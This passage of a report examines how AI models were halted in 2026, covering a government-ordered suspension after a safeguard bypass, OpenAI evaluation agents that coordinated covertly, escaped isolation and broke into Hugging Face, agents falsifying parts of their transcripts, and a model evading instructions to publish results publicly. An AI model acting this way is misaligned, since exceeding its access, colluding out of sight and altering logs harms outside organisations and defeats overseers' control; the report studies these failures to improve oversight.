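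Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, gave it some outside support. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it, though she had received the report from Anthropic. Even if the demonstration was harmless, officials could reasonably have worried that someone who got past the safeguards once might get further next time, and that Mythos-level abilities lay behind them. Anthropic answers that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the bypass reached only into that margin. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers extracted, but it does not settle how far others could have gone with the same approach.

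Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum arrived without any earlier sign of concern, which is hard to reconcile with an official's account of hours of talks that morning. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that officials needed about 75 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the phone. That is most of a 90-minute deadline, which is a good reason for a developer to keep someone on call who has the authority to stop a deployment.

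In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked, because a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference while the facts are unclear. A voluntary pause of a day or two might have avoided a much longer suspension. Anthropic, however, warned that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent them all.

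### The return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday talks had stalled. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, the first access to be restored. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own app, API and coding tools. The company promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", and was still working with the government on access for the rest of its Glasswing partners. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, an outage tracker, lists the suspension as a 19-day incident, Anthropic's longest in a year.

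Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

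Perez points out that the model's return was sequenced and depended on evidence, and that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit how a model is brought back. In June, the two sides had to work out the conditions for its return after the model was offline.

### A switch too coarse for the order

Anthropic showed that a cooperative developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening. But it could not separate one class of people from another, as the letter asked, because it would have needed to verify every user's nationality. Business customers make this harder, because an API key identifies the company, not the employee using the company's software. Collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive, and the next order might use a criterion other than nationality.

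An allowlist would be less disruptive. The developer could keep approved organisations connected while it shut out everyone else, and those organisations could vouch for their own staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend maintaining such a list for this purpose, and Anthropic reached a similar arrangement on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension. If both sides had agreed on a list beforehand, some of the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software might have kept working through the first weekend.

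Such a list helps only if the government trusts it, and in June the government did not. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The Post reported that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 was released.

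A capability limit, two rows above shutdown in the table, ended the dispute. The government had first demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. A crude temporary filter, such as one that sent every request to look for flaws in code to Opus 4.8, might have served as the fix on Friday afternoon. Programmers would have had a worse product for a few weeks instead of none. Officials might still have refused, but Anthropic could have offered them more than an argument about severity. A developer can build and test such broad filters before release, when it has time to find out what they break.

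### Dependence and fallback

Customers' software soon began to fail. The web-hosting company Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, announced at 4:25 a.m. Eastern Time on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Business customers also had to adjust when the model came back. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) advised them not to expect a simple return to business as usual, because of the new safeguards and access terms. None of these accounts includes an estimate of losses.

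Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could switch to one of them. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m. that Friday, 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Users switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded Opus 4.8, but it had also had errors earlier in the week.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which is too short for most companies to start relying on a model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products depend on it.

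In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher with a background in ecology, doubts that off switches work in practice without functioning human backups, because the economic incentives against using the switches are too strong. Suppose a delivery company has let its dispatchers go and relies on a model to plan its routes. Withdrawing the model would strand its lorries, so the company will press the developer to keep it running, and the developer will know that it could lose the customer over a false alarm. If the company still had its dispatchers, they could take over the planning, and the withdrawal would be disruptive but manageable.

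The June withdrawal does not fit her argument neatly. Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic left Fable 5 running when the government asked it to stop. The company disputed the danger, which may fully explain its decision. But it had also just filed to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A fallback protects customers from an outage but does much less to protect the developer's revenue and reputation, so it removes only some of the pressure to keep a model running.

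O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, in their contracts. A safety-critical customer might keep access through an allowlist, return to an earlier model, or switch to conventional software or human operators. The contract should also give the developer the right to restrict the service and exempt emergencies from uptime guarantees. Otherwise, penalties for downtime could pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model. During a withdrawal, the developer should contact its safety-critical customers first. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues add that it may be better to keep AI out in the first place than to rely on a fallback.

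An earlier model may also be a poor substitute. If it can take in less text at once, it will fail on long prompts that the newer one handled. Instructions a customer has refined for one model may work badly with another. Customers can find these problems before a withdrawal by running their systems on the earlier model for a day.

This suggests that a developer should not deploy a model in a way that creates dependencies that would prevent its rollback. The developer would keep the previous version ready to run, with enough servers to carry the traffic, and would ask customers in critical industries to show that they could operate without the new model before they came to depend on it. The developer would also need to avoid such dependencies inside the company, because if engineers let a new model take over the monitoring of other models, they can't withdraw it without losing that monitoring.

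Someone also needs to be responsible for enforcing such a condition. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and other public documents to piece together how developers control the models they use internally. They found one named role with the authority to expand a deployment, but none with the authority to contract it. They acknowledge that companies may have given someone that authority without publishing it.

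### Copies the developer does not hold

A developer's gateway has no effect on copies of the weights that other people run. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 so completely because the weights of a model served through an API never leave the developer's servers. A developer cannot recall published weights, so O'Brien and colleagues leave openly released models out of their framework and call restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

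Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. An intruder might copy the weights, or someone might build an approximate copy of the model from its answers to a great many questions. O'Brien and colleagues also consider a model that copies itself to other data centres, as a computer worm does, and conclude that its developer probably could not control the copies.

A developer can get some copies outside its own systems shut down. A partner company may hold the weights under a contract that can oblige it to follow a withdrawal order. Most large AI services run in cloud providers' data centres, so with the right records a provider could identify a customer running a leaked model at scale and shut the service down. Neither the developer nor a cloud provider can shut down an unauthorised copy running on privately owned machines.

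One company's leaked model can force another company to withdraw a model that has not been stolen. In another of the paper's invented cases, attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on the second company's model. The second company withdraws its model from everyone. It considers keeping access open for allowlisted customers but decides against it, because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

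Withdrawing one model also doesn't remove an ability that other models share. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers, and the government's order applied to neither model.

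## What happened when laboratories had to stop their own agents in 2026?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June on the government's orders. In July, OpenAI had to stop its own agents after they broke into Hugging Face, and it did not learn that they were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. Over the following months, both companies halted training runs and evaluations, mostly by choice.

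The July incident is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

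The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers' models, to measure the models' full ability. The test included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, looking for answers or for information about how the test's scorer worked.

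### The weekend of 11 July

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. For the first two days the agents worked from other parties' systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday and ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of those systems to administrator-level access across several clusters. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board too.

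Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious patterns in routine security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. According to Dubach, a blogger who analysed the company's later report, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. By then, the agents had been taking data from its production systems for more than 57 hours. Hugging Face closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests there may have been a delay over the weekend.

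The safeguards on commercial AI models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first asked frontier models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' filters blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an emergency.

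OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on 21 July, credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face probably did end the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had stopped a day earlier. Large parts of two batches, launched at different times, stopped together early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, and OpenAI's timeline does not mention it. The runs may have reached a time limit or crashed, or someone may have ended them for an unrelated reason. Hugging Face may therefore have faced a much smaller attack on Monday 13 July than on Saturday 11 July.

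### Three earlier chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the same behaviour well before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges this but says the leaders who handled a later security incident were not aware of the board or its importance.

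The clearest chance to stop the run came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and there had been no attack on another company yet. Still, they knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated.

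The evaluation continued until the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July, they had a rebuilt server running with the known flaws blocked. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

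OpenAI did halt the tests and fix the flaws its agents had used, but it then restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks, and the halt failed within about a day. The leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been working together, even though responders had found the message board eight days earlier. If they had known, they might have asked for evidence that the agents would stay isolated before letting the tests resume.

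Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the run, but only if the person who answered the page had decided to stop it. On 27 June the responders had two weeks to stop the run and let it continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

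### Stopping the agents and tracing the attack

After leaving Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own research network. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The agents did much of their damage during that delay. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Just over an hour later they gained full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not report that they used the sensor credentials to interfere with its monitoring, but a longer delay would have given them the chance to do so.

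Responders still had to clean up after ending the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six workloads the agents had started, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. A clean-up can miss material that other agents can use. In one of the compromises on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

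OpenAI did not yet know about its connection to Hugging Face. It had contacted the company on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

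Hugging Face had the server's address and a log of the attack, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI had the agents and their messages but had not connected them to the attack, which it had read about in the news. A routine request to replace some passwords revealed the connection. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

Containment took longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut most of its research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack and locked up the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the main model. The next day it found and shut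 down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving a small amount of traffic.

That last discovery came ten days after the alert. A laboratory can hold many checkpoints of one model, and staff may be using them in separate projects. A company that wants to stop a model quickly therefore needs an up-to-date list of the model's copies and the jobs using them. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and stop evaluations across the whole company by model, task or type of work.

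### Did OpenAI's rules already require a pause?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that sets out what the company will do when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, the highest of which is "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

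Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, both AI safety campaign groups, told Nolan that the July model appeared to meet the description. Johnson said this could be disputed because the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not include the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

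OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and its Safety and Security Committee. On 28 July OpenAI said it would also put the results through the framework's review process. In its technical report a month later, OpenAI did not assign the July model a level.

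The evidence favours the critics on the second condition, though the wording leaves OpenAI a defence. In the same report, OpenAI writes that its agents had attacked "hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's own idea of a well-protected target. However, the agents had started with credentials that other people had left exposed online, and hundreds of them had pooled their work. The threshold was written for one model, and it is unclear how it applies to a group.

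OpenAI halted development of the July model the day Nolan's article appeared. The remaining disagreement is over whether the framework required this, and whether OpenAI should also have stopped work on other models of similar ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, had also taken part in the attack. If a company doesn't have to apply its own threshold while it investigates, the threshold is not much help in the first days, when staff most need to know whether to stop.

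### OpenAI's other pauses

OpenAI had paused one model before July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it traced the Hugging Face attack, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring. In one case, employees told the model to post results only to the company's Slack, but it worked for an hour to get around its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI then paused internal access to the model.

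OpenAI's engineers turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When they replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. This is the clearest example of restart conditions among the 2026 cases, although OpenAI set the conditions and graded the results itself.

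The pause could not undo the publication. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but others had already used the method in their own entries to the same public contest. One entry came from an Anthropic model that had read the post during another company's test. The improvements were also limited to a narrow area. OpenAI explained in its 21 July statement that it had deliberately left such safeguards off during the ExploitGym runs.

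The largest set of pauses followed the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed each piece of work separately. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post, *Path to Astra* (2026).

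A separate finding had added to the delay. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a "significant number" of these projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI paused this work because of a test result, before any known attack by the model.

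Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. In its own post, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as the reasons for slowing down. The two-week figure covers only part of the disruption. If OpenAI paused the largest run when it traced the attack on 20 July, that run was on hold for 39 days.

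OpenAI has not published what the pauses cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. Smaller training runs and product work continued, so OpenAI could keep many of its machines in use.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents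 had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The September event was far less serious than the July attack, but the response was broader, which suggests that the company had become readier to stop.

In June, an agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but its developer did not learn of this until August. The government received the developer's report in September.

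### Anthropic's halts

When OpenAI announced its pauses in August, Anthropic claimed that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If those weeks led up to the post, the pause was already under way when Axios reported the claim. Anthropic might reply that it stopped the work to improve security and had not seen its models misbehave in training as OpenAI's had.

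According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. Meta made a similar disclosure in early August about a model it was developing, and blamed a configuration error by an outside testing company. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) links these disclosures to the renewed push for an AI kill-switch bill.

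Outside testing also divides control over stopping an agent, because the developer may run the model while another company runs the test environment. Anthropic could avoid that problem by halting all external cyber evaluations, but it then lost whatever those tests would have revealed about its models.

### Where the time went

The table compares the cases. All dates are in 2026, and blank cells are unknown or do not apply.

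| Case | First sign | Detection | Attribution | Halt | Disclosure | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model in internal use | | | | | 20 July | Several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI, cyber evaluations before the attack | Late May | 27 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 August | 7 July |
| Hugging Face, intrusion into its systems | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 13 July | 16 July | |
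| OpenAI, ExploitGym and the model behind the attack | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | 19–29 July | 21 July | |
| OpenAI, RL on models intended for release | | | | | 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | | | | | 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI, Astra work below the new security standard | Early August | 6 August | | 7 August | 7 August | In stages |
| Anthropic, external cyber evaluations | | | | | 31 August | |
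| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | | | | | 31 August | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, training run of 20 September | 20 September | | | By 25 September | By 25 September | |
| Medicare portal | June | August | | | September, to the government | |

Before the attack, the longest delay at OpenAI was the month between the internal team's observation in late May and the alert on 27 June. Another eight days passed before the halt. For Hugging Face, the longest delay was the week between cutting off the attackers and learning who had been running them. In OpenAI's second response, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to a halt. Shutting down the last checkpoint took ten days.

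In the Medicare case, the developer took between one and three months to discover the access, then between a day and two months to tell the government, so discovery probably took longer. For the Astra work, the longest interval was the wait to resume. The same is probably true of the largest RL run, which stayed on hold for at least ten days after the announcement. In the September case, OpenAI took at most five days to widen its pause, and the time to resumption is unknown. The dates for the long-horizon model, the two-week RL pause and Anthropic's halts are too incomplete to show which interval was longest.

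In the July incident, the time to halt (from the first detectable sign to the end of the activity at every site) was 32 days, even counting only from the alert of 27 June. Little of that time went to the shutdown itself, since OpenAI shut down ExploitGym within a day of deciding to. A faster off switch would have saved hours on 19 July, whereas a decision to stop on 27 June could have prevented the attack. The comparison in the table is biased, though, because it includes only agents that someone eventually caught.

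### What company accounts cannot establish

The decision of 27 June is the most important in the sequence, and only OpenAI has described it. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. So no independent investigator has established what the on-call staff knew, whether anyone argued for stopping, or why news of the message board's discovery did not reach the leaders handling the outage.

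The outside investigators had unusual but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

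The records may contain errors that the agents introduced. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents could not alter, but an outsider could not check this without access to that record.

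METR has since called for outsiders to investigate such incidents more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which METR accepts could take weeks or months. Without such investigations, only the company itself judges whether it is safe to end a pause.

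A company also cannot report incidents it has not found. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found a few smaller cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, but nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Two months later it disclosed that its agents had also probed government websites that summer.

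## What do other industries and past AI incidents show about stopping in time?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew which test was scanning the company's network and advised against stopping it. People have failed in similar ways to stop much simpler machines. Perez traces how escalators, chemical plants and railways came to have rules on who may stop them and on what signal. He also examines about 1,400 recorded AI incidents to find out what, if anything, ended them.

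### Escalators

Anyone who sees a person in trouble on an escalator may stop it just by pressing a button. After the accident at Davis station that killed Steven McCluskey, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone can press the red button at the top or bottom and should then call 911, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) also tells riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, which is sensible because few people will think to look for one once someone is in trouble.

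More than a dozen people passed McCluskey in 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two of them briefly tried to free him. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, which brought transit staff, but Infobae says nobody had yet called emergency services when an employee stopped the escalator. A station inspector had been on duty since 4:45 that morning but was working through the station's opening checklist.

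Indifference is only part of the explanation. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two people who pulled at McCluskey also tried to help, but they did not use the button. In the later accident at the same station, the rider just ahead pressed the button, and the person who fell suffered a hand injury, according to WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026).

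Trained people with a clear duty to stop also often fail to. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. OpenAI's new rule likewise leaves less to the judgement of the person on duty, because staff must pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

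The escalator is a poor model for who should be able to stop an AI system. A bystander can see a trapped rider, but usually only a few employees can read an agent's logs. A stop that anyone could use would also be easy to abuse. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An AI system therefore has to check who is ordering it to stop, but this can shut out someone with a good reason to stop it. In a hypothetical case from Perez, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He would require a manual control on such equipment. That would work for an oven, but there is no equivalent place to put one for a model in a distant data centre.

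### Process plants

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that may be hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the shutdown as a sequence with several layers of protection:

1. Operators respond to an alarm and try to correct the problem.
2. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, losing power or the signal has the same effect.
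3. Relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if the shutdown fails.

In the United States, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers can refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but refusing does not stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

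At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms correctly showed high pressure at 2:51 a.m. The operators blamed condensation in the pipes, a common, long-standing problem, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. OpenAI's responders may have made a similar error on 27 June if they attributed the alarms to the normal behaviour of a hacking test. An alarm that usually has a harmless explanation needs a second check that does not rely on that explanation. Before a 2004 explosion in Glasgow, no alarm sounded because gas had leaked into a basement without a detector.

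Attackers can also target the shutdown system itself. The makers of Triton, malicious software found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, designed it to reprogram the controllers that perform the emergency shutdown. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

An operator halting a training run in which the model uses tools also has to follow a sequence, but a safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a reactor. Engineers can specify a reactor's safe state in temperatures, pressures and valve positions, then test whether the plant reaches it. The safe state for an agent halfway through moving a company's records depends on the task, and perhaps nobody has worked it out beforehand. Operators of process plants also have more trustworthy evidence. A chemical reaction cannot change its own pressure readings, and it was human attackers who tampered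 with the plant's safety controllers. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified some of their own transcripts.

### Railways

Trains share tracks, and signals normally allow only one train into each section at a time. A train that stops unexpectedly becomes an obstacle for the one behind it, so its crew has to warn others as well as brake.

The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which Perez consulted, required the guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he had to clip small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail a quarter, half and three-quarters of a mile from the train. A following driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed with caution. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and other staff who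 might come across an obstruction had to carry detonators.

Walking that distance takes about a quarter of an hour. As trains became faster, they needed more room to stop, so the guard would have had to walk further. Railways turned to telephones, radio and a wire clip that connects the two rails. The clip makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train change to danger without anyone having to decide.

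Passengers can raise an alarm too, but on current trains the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In a similar evacuation at Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off the train. In both cases the alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. Investigators said a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park may have contributed to the Clapham Common incident.

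A train can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. An AI developer could similarly disable a safeguard by withdrawing a model that its staff rely on to monitor other models.

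False alarms are another problem. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Railways have advantages that AI companies lack. Controllers can see which sections of track are occupied, and the trains on a line respond to one signalling system. No controller oversees all the companies whose models, tools and servers make up an AI agent. A train also cannot leave the rails to get round a red signal, while OpenAI's agents found a way to reconnect to the internet soon after their tests resumed.

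### Stock exchanges

A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2012, the trigger is a fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 per cent each halt trading on all US stock exchanges for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m. A 20 per cent fall at any time ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020.

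An automatic trading halt doesn't require anyone to find the courage to order it, and traders know beforehand how long it will last. But the threshold that triggers it is hard to set. In the US "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour without reaching the 10 per cent threshold then in force. China introduced thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had ended trading early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made the falls worse.

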